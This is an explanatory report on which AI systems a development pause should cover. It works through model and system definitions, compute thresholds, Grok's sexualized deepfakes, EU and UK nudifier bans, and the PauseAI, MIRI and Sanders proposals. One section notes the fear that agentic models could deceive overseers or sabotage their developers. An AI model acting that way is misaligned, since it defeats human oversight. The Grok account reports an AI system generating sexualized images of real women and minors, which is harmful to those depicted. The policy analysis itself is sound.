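# Which AI systems a development pause should cover: chatbots, image and video generators, and generative features in creative software

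## What a pause has to define, and how the systems in question work

A development pause, or moratorium, is a halt to training or releasing some class of AI systems. A company can adopt one voluntarily, and a government can impose one by law. Whoever proposes a pause has to write a scope clause, which defines the systems and activities it covers. Ordinary products make this clause difficult to write. For example, Adobe's photo editor, Photoshop, has a function called Generative Fill, which lets the user select part of a picture and type a description, then fills the selection with something to match. The clause would have to make clear whether Generative Fill could keep working during a government pause.

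Most proposed pauses would probably not cover chatbots, image and video generators, or generative features in creative software, but small changes in wording could bring them in. The outcome depends on whether the rule applies to a trained network, a product, or a function inside a product, and on what it forbids people to do with it.

### Models, systems and embedded features

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus their architecture. Parameters are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts, and the architecture specifies the calculation that uses them. People use a system, which consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in input and delivers output, and the configuration that ties these parts together. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction, treating a model as a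 system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

Sun and colleagues applied their definition to the parts of a chatbot. Under it, the model includes the weights, which make up nearly all the parameters, and any adapter, a small trained add-on that adjusts a finished model. It excludes the system prompt, a standing instruction that the company places ahead of every conversation, and any database in which the chatbot looks things up. Safety filters are harder to classify because some contain trained parameters and some are just lists of rules. Companies often sell the whole bundle as a "model", so a pause on "models" that doesn't define the term could lead to disputes about which parts it covers.

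An embedded feature is a function inside a larger program that calls a model. The feature can stay the same while the models it offers change, and some of those models may belong to other companies. Photoshop's Generative Fill is an example. In *More control, Smarter results, Powered by Nano Banana, FLUX Kontext*, a post on Adobe's user forum, Srishti_Bali (2026) explains that users select an area, click Generative Fill, choose a model from a menu and type a prompt. The menu includes Google's Nano Banana, Black Forest Labs' FLUX Kontext and Adobe's own Firefly. Two months later, MeredithStotzner (2026) announced in *Firefly Image 5 (Preview) in Photoshop Generative Fill* that a newer Firefly model had been added in the test version of Photoshop.

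In November 2026, Adobe (2026) previewed connections that will let other companies' AI agents operate its creative programs. An agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks in several steps. The European Commission treats agents as typically being systems that contain a general-purpose model. So one system, the agent, may soon operate another, whose embedded feature calls a second model.

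Suppose, then, that a rule reads: "No one may release new AI that generates images."

If a pause defines "AI" as models, Google, Black Forest Labs and Adobe cannot release new image models. Adobe can still ship next year's Photoshop, even with new generative functions, provided they run on a model that is already out. If "AI" means systems, next year's Photoshop is arguably a new system that generates images, in which case Adobe cannot ship any of it, including non-generative tools such as crop. A laboratory could still post the weights of a new image model for anyone to download, since weights without an interface are not a system. If "AI" means embedded features, Adobe has to remove the new generative functions from Photoshop before shipping it, but a new website that only generates images can open because it is not a feature of a larger product.

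Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the difference between an app and the model behind it. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app whose two developers were convicted by a Shanghai court in September 2025 of producing obscene material. The court faulted the app's makers rather than the underlying model, because it found that parts of the app outside the model had drawn out the behavior. A rule about models would not have addressed that fault. In Italy, by contrast, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 partly over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI got the service back by adding disclosures, but any personal data the model had absorbed may well have stayed in it.

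### Training, post-training, release and use

Training, in the narrow sense, is the first large run that turns random parameters into a working model, which developers also call pre-training. Post-training is any later training, including fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a style or task. Release means making a model or system available to others as a product, through a connection that other programs can call, or as a file to download. Use means running the model or system.

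AI companies have lately paused some of these but not others. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks and separately pushed back its release schedule. It also describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. That would restrict a single use of a model, inside the company that made it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach in the summer of 2026 had forced his company to pause its own model training. A training pause by itself leaves models already on sale available to the people who use them.

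The EU's AI Act is a poor source of wording for a development pause. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER I*, a law firm's reprint of the Act's opening articles, lists rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. For general-purpose models, the list mentions only placing on the market, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) defines as first making the model available in the Union. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which appears in the text of *Recital 100*, also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A pause that stops laboratories from training models would therefore need new wording.

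Post-training is the activity a drafter is most likely to forget. It can cost very little compared with the original training run, and Recital 97 says that developers may fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one. Even a small adapter alters the model under Sun and colleagues' definition. A halt on "training new models" might therefore stop an illustrator from fitting an image model to a personal style, or let a laboratory keep improving its best chatbot for years, depending on how a court reads "new".

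For Generative Fill, a halt on training or post-training would stop the results from improving, but the feature would keep working. A halt on release would keep the next Firefly model inside Adobe. Only a halt on use would switch the feature off, and it would work unevenly, because a company can quickly shut down a model on its own servers, but copies that people have already downloaded would keep running.

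### How a chatbot produces text

A chatbot is a system built around a language model. Ordinary software splits the user's message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes the sequence to the model. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into the probability that each token comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" gets a probability close to one. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

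A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. If token *i* has the score *z_i* and the temperature is *τ*, its probability is exp(*z_i*/*τ*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. The system picks the most likely token almost every time at a low temperature and picks rarer tokens more often at a high one. Sun and colleagues don't count temperature as part of the model because anyone running the system can change it without changing any parameters.

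Training on the same task sets the model's parameters. During pre-training, the model computes probabilities for the next token of existing text, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts every parameter to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Post-training then uses example conversations, human ratings and problems with checkable answers to turn a network that continues text into one that answers questions. Sun and colleagues point out that post-training makes the model less representative of its training data, since offensive text, for instance, is much rarer in its output than in a random sample of that data.

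The same loop can produce conversation, a poem, a computer program or a command that other software then executes. This last use turns a chatbot into an agent, and it is the main reason people who worry about losing control of AI worry most about models of this kind.

### How a diffusion model makes an image or a video

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, developers add a known amount of random noise to a captioned picture and adjust the network until it can estimate which part is noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove the noise a little at a time.

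Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, break the process into its parts. A text encoder, a network that converts text into lists of numbers, processes the prompt once. The denoising network then runs 10 to 50 times on a compressed version of the picture, with the encoded prompt as a guide. Finally a decoder expands the result into pixels, again once. In terms of arithmetic:

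total work = text encoding + (number of steps × work per step) + decoding

Even at 10 steps, the denoising came to more than 90 percent of the total in the models they analyzed.

The prompt steers the picture through a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the denoising network runs once with the prompt and once without it, and the software pushes the picture further in the direction that the prompt changed the result. This brings the picture closer to what the prompt describes but doubles the computation per step. Generative Fill applies this general kind of process to a marked region of an existing picture, which is called inpainting.

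The text encoder is often a network that somebody else trained earlier for another purpose, which complicates the definition of a model. T5, for example, appears in several image generators but began as Google's language model. Sun and colleagues would count the encoder, denoiser and decoder as a single model if they produce one result together and cannot produce it separately. That seems sensible, but it means an "image model" can contain a language model.

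Video generation extends the method over time. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025) analyses Wan2.1, an openly available video model that has the same three parts, but whose denoiser processes all the frames of a clip together. The denoiser divides the compressed clip into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a few frames, and relates every block to every other, which keeps a face consistent from one moment to the next. A clip of 81 frames at 720 by 1280 pixels comes to roughly 76,000 blocks. Because the comparisons cover every pair of blocks, the work grows with the square of the number of blocks, and doubling the length of a clip can nearly quadruple the computation.

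The term "video generator" covers a very wide range of systems. On one high-end chip, the larger version of Wan2.1 took about 31 minutes to make a roughly five-second clip. AnimateDiff, a lightweight model that makes shorter and smaller clips, took under a second and used about one three-thousandth of the energy.

The division between chatbots and image generators is also less clear than it used to be. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of content, such as text and images. Some use diffusion to generate images, and others generate images as tokens, much as they generate text. CGW's *Adobe announces new AI innovations, assistants, and models across Creative Cloud* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) among the models that run Generative Fill. This model comes from the same family as Google's chatbot models. The Generative Fill button in Photoshop looks the same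 whether the user picks Firefly, a dedicated image model, or Nano Banana, which is related to a general-purpose model.

### Training compute and FLOP

Many proposals set their limits by training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a decimal point. Delavande and colleagues note that, by convention, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two FLOP.

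A model with *P* parameters performs about one multiply-and-add per parameter for each token, so it needs roughly 2*P* FLOP per token to run. Training also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4*P* more, for a total of about 6*P* per token. Training a hypothetical language model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text would therefore take 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

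FLOP, an amount of work, is easily confused with FLOP per second, which is a speed. The Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and Delavande and colleagues reached a little under half of that in practice. At that rate, a single chip would need more than three years for the imaginary model. Developers use thousands of chips at once, which shortens the time but doesn't change the number of FLOP.

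Training compute also excludes the computation used to run the model after training. The 31 minutes Wan2.1 takes to generate a short video clip do not count towards its training compute. A compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, therefore does not reflect how much computation a model needs to run or how many people run it.

### Who is asking for a pause

The call with the most signatures is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had 71,390 at one recent count. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon were among its backers at launch, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton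 Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). PauseAI's *FAQ* says the group wants to stop development of only the largest general-purpose systems and that almost all existing AI would stay legal. In September 2026 more than 60 civil society organizations and experts demanded a halt to "frontier AI", the usual term for the most advanced models, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Their statement, carried in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), covers development, deployment and sale.

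Others want something short of a pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI's founders have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and Amodei wants the government to have the power to block training or releases.

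Nearly all of these people have the most capable general systems in mind, not photo editors, but the scope of a pause is still disputed. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objected that Amodei's plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses now use. The Axios story in Ya Libnan contrasts this with a long-standing worry among safety advocates that people can download small models and customize them until few guardrails remain. Some campaigners also have complaints that have little to do with a model's size. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition from popular online video makers for a global slowdown, objects to deepfakes and to artists having to compete with copies of themselves. An image generator far too small to count as frontier AI can cause both problems.

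## Choosing the harm the pause is meant to prevent

What a pause should cover depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Someone who fears faked photographs would probably include Photoshop's Generative Fill, but someone who fears that AI will escape human control has little reason to. Campaigners for limits on AI also worry about artists' livelihoods and about the electricity and water that data centers use. These worries call for pausing different systems, and often different activities.

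### Loss of control and other catastrophes

People who fear losing control of AI worry most about large general-purpose models working as agents, which might make long plans, deceive their overseers or help to build a more capable successor. A pause based on this fear would cover the training of models more capable than today's. It would probably also cover a company's own use of such a model before release, because the model could already sabotage its developer at that stage. PauseAI (2024) proposes roughly this. It would halt the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but would not restrict narrow AI, meaning AI built for one task or a small family of tasks.

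Under a halt on new models, companies could keep selling their existing chatbots but could not upgrade them to more capable models. Most dedicated image and video generators would fall outside the pause because a model that only produces images or video has few ways to act on the world, although some people argue that video models are a step towards general AI. Google's image generator Nano Banana is a harder case because it is tied to the company's chatbot models. A pause might stop Google from training a successor, even though many Photoshop users know Nano Banana only as a way to fill in a background.

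Preventing other catastrophes would require a different list of systems. A specialized model that designs proteins or genetic sequences could conceivably help someone engineer a dangerous virus, and most definitions would class it as narrow AI. A pause meant to prevent engineered pandemics would have to name such models, because a blanket exemption for narrow AI would leave them out. Such a pause would still not need to cover image generators.

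### Sexual deepfakes, fraud and false evidence

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person. To prevent deepfakes, a pause would have to cover image, video and voice generators, including very small ones, and the editing features that use them. It could leave out text-only chatbots, however capable. If the pause were also meant to prevent fraud, it would have to cover chatbots too, because they can write convincing scam messages. If it were meant to prevent false evidence, it would have to extend to ordinary photo editing. A driver could use Generative Fill to add a dent to a photo of a car and send it to an insurer, but could also paint the dent by hand, which no AI pause would prevent.

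The larger difficulty is that the models needed to make these fakes are already available. A halt on development would hold back better fakes but do little about the current ones, as an episode involving the chatbot Grok illustrates.

Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also works inside his social network, X. According to a report on Newswav, X introduced a feature on December 29, 2025 that let users alter real photographs, including to undress people, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. Users made the requests in posts, and Grok published many of the results in its public replies.

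AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analyzed more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of them. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over one day. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41 percent, contained sexualized images of women.

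The highest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had made in eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualized, which implies about three million in total. This total is higher than The New York Times' partly because the Times counted images of women over nine days, while the Center also counted men and children and covered two more days. The Center also used a broad definition, which included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

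The number of images of children is less certain. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts it at at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure appears to be the Center's extrapolation and would correspond to only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make the total roughly a fifth higher or lower. Even the lower total would be more than 18,000 images in eleven days.

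X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14, Newswav reports. Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, although Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described US government intervention as limited. The British regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

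If a pause on training or new releases had begun on December 30, Grok's image feature would have kept running unchanged because it was already out. The measures aimed at the abuse restricted a product and one use of it.

The case also shows how an embedded feature can escape a rule. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle notes that X has published three annual reports under the Act without assessing Grok in any of them, even though Grok is part of X's service or closely tied to it. The European Commission has not yet decided its case against X. A pause that lets companies list which of their systems it covers would risk the same omission.

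### Bans on "nudify" tools

Governments have since passed laws against tools that undress people in photographs, often called nudifiers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

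The ban does not stop anyone from developing image models. Recital 12 of the regulation, part of the explanatory text, says that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate and manipulate images. A provider breaks the rule by putting a system on the market or into service in either of two situations:

- The provider intends the system to make the prohibited material.
- The prohibited material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

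A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Adobe can therefore keep offering Generative Fill in Europe as long as its safeguards are good enough, and an illustrator can keep using it for anything lawful.

The recital treats increasing the nudity in an existing intimate picture as a prohibited manipulation, but not changing the picture's background or contrast. It also excludes from the ban realistic pictures of partial nudity that do not reveal intimate parts. Many of the bikini and underwear edits of adults in the Grok scandal would therefore probably fall outside the ban, though other laws might cover them. Anyone who cites Grok as the reason for a rule should check that the rule covers what Grok did.

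Enforcement has barely started. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta about how their app stores, search engine and social networks deal with nudifiers. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

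Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. To avoid using a real person's photo, the investigators tested the sites with a realistic AI-generated one. No site rejected the image because of its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. These results give little reason to trust the sites' safeguards, though they do not prove that the sites broke the new law, which protects identifiable people.

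At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labeled as Qwen. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so anyone can download and run them. If the labels are right, these sites could keep using the model during a halt on new image models.

British law targets both the creation of fake intimate images and the tools used to make them. SWGfL, an online safety charity, explains that since February 6, 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create a fake intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask another person to do so. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) guides police on further offences aimed at nudification tools. Banning the "making" of these tools comes closer to restricting development than anything in the EU ban, and it might cover someone who fine-tunes an open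 model to undress people. But the offence concerns tools for making fake intimate images, so general research on image models can continue.

### Creative workers' income and the use of their work

Artists and performers object that AI companies trained models on their work without permission, and that the resulting systems compete with them for jobs. A drafter could easily treat these two complaints as one.

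Their organizations have mostly asked for consent, payment and disclosure. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, ended its 2023 strike with a contract that requires film and television producers to get consent and pay for digital replicas of actors. That year the Writers Guild of America also won terms that stop studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or forcing writers to use AI. In 2024, thousands of musicians, actors and authors signed a statement calling for an end to the unlicensed use of creative works in AI training. Neither the contracts nor the statement calls for a general halt to building more capable models.

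A pause designed around training data would cover any model whose developer used creative work without a license. That would include image, music and video generators of every size, and most chatbots, since their developers trained them on large amounts of copyrighted text. It would exclude a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures. A pause designed to protect creative workers' income could not make that exception, because an illustrator loses the same commission whether or not the competing model's developer paid for its training data. It would have to cover systems according to the work they replace, including Generative Fill and quite possibly some older software.

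Alongside its main proposal, PauseAI calls for a ban on training AI systems on copyrighted material, which it says would help with copyright problems, slow the growth of inequality and slow progress towards superintelligence. The main proposal applies to models above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, above a trillion parameters, or with capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. The copyright measure has no minimum size, so it would cover an image generator trained with a thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

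Its wording also goes further than the artists' statement. Copyright usually arises automatically when someone creates a work, and a work remains copyrighted after its owner licenses it. Adobe says it trained Firefly on licensed Adobe Stock pictures and on works whose copyright had expired. Taken literally, a ban on training with copyrighted material would rule out the stock pictures and even stop illustrators from training small models on their own drawings. PauseAI may well have meant only unlicensed material. If so, the clause needs the word "unlicensed".

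It is hard to judge whether the measure would do much to slow progress toward superintelligence. It would affect the largest chatbots as well as image generators, and replacing the chatbots' training text would be expensive. But if licensed material stayed legal, the richest companies could buy the most of it, so the companies closest to superintelligence might lose less time than their smaller competitors.

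### Electricity and water

Someone who wants to limit AI's use of electricity and water has little reason to consider a model's intelligence. Data centers use electricity whether their chips are training a language model or generating a cartoon, and many also evaporate water to cool the equipment. The water a task uses depends on the site, the cooling method and the source of the electricity, none of which is part of a model's definition.

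Training compute is a poor guide here because it excludes use. Take the 31 minutes that the larger Wan2.1 model needs on one chip to make a short video. If the chip draws 700 watts, the maximum for a common version of Nvidia's H100, then:

0.7 kilowatts × 31/60 hours ≈ 0.36 kilowatt-hours per clip

At the same power, training the 8-billion-parameter language model from the earlier example would take about 21,000 kilowatt-hours. Generating somewhat under 60,000 video clips would use as much electricity, and a popular video service could produce that many in a day. These figures ignore cooling and the rest of the computer, but they show why a rule meant to save energy can't simply exempt image and video generators or cover only training.

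A training pause might not lower data centers' total consumption of power and water, since companies could use the idle chips to serve more customers. Limiting that consumption would address the problem more directly. Halting the construction of new data centers, as some US legislators have proposed, would too, though existing ones would keep running. Either measure would affect chatbots and generative features that run on a company's servers, but not a small image model running on a laptop. It would also affect computing unrelated to AI, unless the drafter found a way to exclude it.

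### Whether to widen a pause to win allies

Campaigners whose main fear is extinction could still include image generators in a pause for political reasons. Illustrators and actors can point to losses they are suffering now, and some of them are famous. If a wider pause brought them into the campaign, it might have a better chance of becoming law.

da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, make the case for a broad movement. Their argument is that policymakers who already accept the danger won't act until enough voters care about it. They describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them at a conference but asked for more public support. They also expect the movement to grow faster once people see that it protects their own immediate interests and not just future generations. The authors were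 raising money for PauseAI, and one politician's remark is thin evidence. Still, they report that their largest protest drew 300 people, which suggests that the movement could use some allies.

Critics within effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long worked on AI safety, object to this sort of coalition politics. They worry that allying with environmentalists, copyright lobbyists and people who oppose AI in general will turn the campaign towards systems that have little to do with extinction, such as image generators. They add that some of the resulting rules could make things worse by concentrating AI in a few large companies and discouraging independent safety research.

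The best reply to the critics is that a campaign can have broad alliances and still make a narrow demand. Da Rui and Fournes want partners from across the political mainstream, but they ask only for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI. They also list being mistaken for Luddites and drifting from the mission among the ways their movement could fail. To prevent this, PauseAI keeps its distance from general anti-AI sentiment and can revoke a local chapter's right to use its name. Supporters of the copyright measure can also point out that it would restrict the training of frontier chatbots as well as image generators, so it isn't a detour from the campaign's goal.

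The critics can answer that allies will want something in return. An artists' union that joins to secure consent and payment could reasonably leave once AI companies offer both, and those companies could then keep training more capable models on properly licensed data. The campaign would have used its influence to win a settlement that does almost nothing to prevent loss of control. Rules for message discipline don't solve this, because the allies would have achieved their own goals.

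The critics seem to be right about the scope clause, but not about alliances in general. Adding image generators to a pause meant to prevent extinction does very little to reduce that risk, and it gives every company that makes a photo editor a reason to oppose the pause. Artists and safety campaigners can support each other's bills without merging them. A separate law on training data would also let artists keep their protections if the pause ended.

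## What existing pause proposals cover

Few published pause proposals mention image generators, video generators or photo editors. Whether a proposal covers them often depends on how the reader interprets a broad word such as "powerful" or "deceive".

### Models more powerful than GPT-4

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

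The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause only on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that people could keep using systems already on the market, that other AI research could continue, and that the pause would affect very few developers. Existing chatbots, image generators and photo editors would have kept working. A laboratory could also have released a model more powerful than GPT-4 during the six months if it had finished training the model before the pause began.

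The meaning of "more powerful" is less clear for a model that makes pictures. GPT-4 produced only text when it came out, so any image generator was better at drawing. The FAQ rephrases the test as "larger than GPT-4" and suggests a limit on training compute, which most researchers then considered a good proxy for a model's power. Either measure allows a comparison between an image model and a language model. But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so other developers would have had to guess where the limit was.

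Emad Mostaque signed the letter while running Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability could have kept training its image models throughout the pause because they took far less compute than GPT-4.

The letter's reasons for a pause applied to more systems than its scope clause covered. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes the letter's question of whether machines should flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth". The institute acknowledged in its FAQ that AI systems "of any capacity" contribute to misinformation and harm workers, and cited other measures it had supported against such harms, including the EU's AI Act.

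PauseAI kept GPT-4 as the benchmark but added numerical limits. Its pause covers any general system that has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The third criterion is now the most restrictive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two chatbot models that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Both also have fewer than a trillion parameters, so they fall below both numerical limits. But they outperform the original GPT-4 on many tests, so the third criterion would probably stop anyone from training another model like them.

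That third test requires regulators to predict what a model will be able to do, because they have to apply it before the model is trained. It would also suit image generators poorly, since they are better than the original GPT-4 at making pictures but can do little else. PauseAI avoids this second problem by limiting the tests to general systems and exempting narrow AI. It does not define narrow AI, but gives image recognition for diagnosing cancer as an example.

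The exemption may not apply to the rest of the proposal. PauseAI also wants to require an international agency's approval for new training runs of models above a certain size, giving a billion parameters as an example. This rule refers to "AI models", not just general ones. Taken literally, it would cover many image and video models, including the larger version of Wan2.1, which has 14 billion parameters. Adobe might need the agency's permission to train its next Firefly model, even though the main pause would not cover Firefly.

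The agency would also approve deployments, and PauseAI gives no minimum size for those. Read literally, this could require approval for a new version of Generative Fill, which seems to conflict with PauseAI's assurance that it wants to stop only the largest general systems. The group may have left out the word "general" by mistake. Requiring approval is also much milder than a ban, but it could affect a small developer in much the same way if the agency took a year to answer.

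PauseAI's supplementary measures include making the creators of a model liable for crimes that people commit with it. This could matter more to an image company than the pause itself. A company that runs its own generator can block requests for fake nudes, but one that publishes its model's weights cannot control how others use them, so liability might lead it to stop publishing. PauseAI also suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, and gives as an example the Transformer, a network design that made today's language models possible. Many image and video generators use the same design, so such a limit could slow their development too.

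### A treaty with compute thresholds

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft is a treaty, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. It sorts new training runs by the compute they use:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans the run.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer needs approval and the authorities monitor the run.
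- Below 10^22 FLOP, the developer needs no permission.

The ban starts at a tenth of PauseAI's figure. The 8-billion-parameter example model from earlier, at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, would need approval.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and because they think setting the limit too high is far worse than setting it too low. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP a few years from now could be much more capable than one trained with that much today. Under the treaty, people could keep using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, but nobody could train another model at that scale.

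The draft separately bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, closing a gap in the 2023 letter. Inspectors would have to add up successive rounds of post-training on the same model, since a company could otherwise evade the cap by splitting one long run into several short ones. The cap would not affect hobbyists. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of one novelist's work would take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 1/200,000 of the limit.

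The thresholds apply to image and video models as well as language models. Many of these models would probably fall in the monitored range, and the largest video models might exceed the threshold for the ban. The draft allows exceptions for activities that the authorities judge safe, and it includes a whitelist of permitted techniques. A film studio could therefore ask for permission to train a larger video model, though its chances would depend partly on whether the whitelist included diffusion methods.

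Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, so the exemptions matter a great deal in practice. PauseAI's main proposal covers an image model only if someone shows that it is general, while the MIRI draft covers a large image model unless someone exempts it. MIRI's approach is harder to evade, because a laboratory cannot escape the rule by describing a general model as an image tool. However, it would also put much ordinary image research unrelated to superintelligence under the supervision of an international body.

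The treaty's rules on chips could affect creative companies that never train a model. The treaty prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a large visual-effects studio could easily afford. The studio could keep generating video, but it would have to move its chips to a place that inspectors can visit.

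That limit fits the ban on large training runs fairly well. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need more than four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 16 days, so a small group could carry out a run that legally required approval without anyone noticing. Judging by their numbers, Scher and colleagues seem to accept some unapproved runs of this size in order to leave small users alone.

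Because better algorithms could make any compute limit ineffective, the treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues want to target only research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, so most work on image quality would presumably continue. A method for training diffusion models with less compute is harder to classify, since some developers now use diffusion to build language models too.

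### Superintelligence and its precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. It has little chance of passing in the current Republican-controlled Congress.

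The temporary pause has the clearer boundary. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill's official summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

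This part of the bill would halt work on new frontier chatbots but not on most dedicated image and video generators. Stan reports that once the halt ended, companies would have to get a charter from the new department before they could develop or sell advanced AI, which could affect Photoshop. If Google's Nano Banana counted as advanced AI, Adobe might need a charter to keep offering it in Generative Fill, even if all of Adobe's own models were far below the limit.

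The permanent ban depends on abilities instead of compute, and its sponsors seem to have narrowed it before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording could have covered chatbots already on sale. The Future of Life Institute had described AI systems as human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks in 2023.

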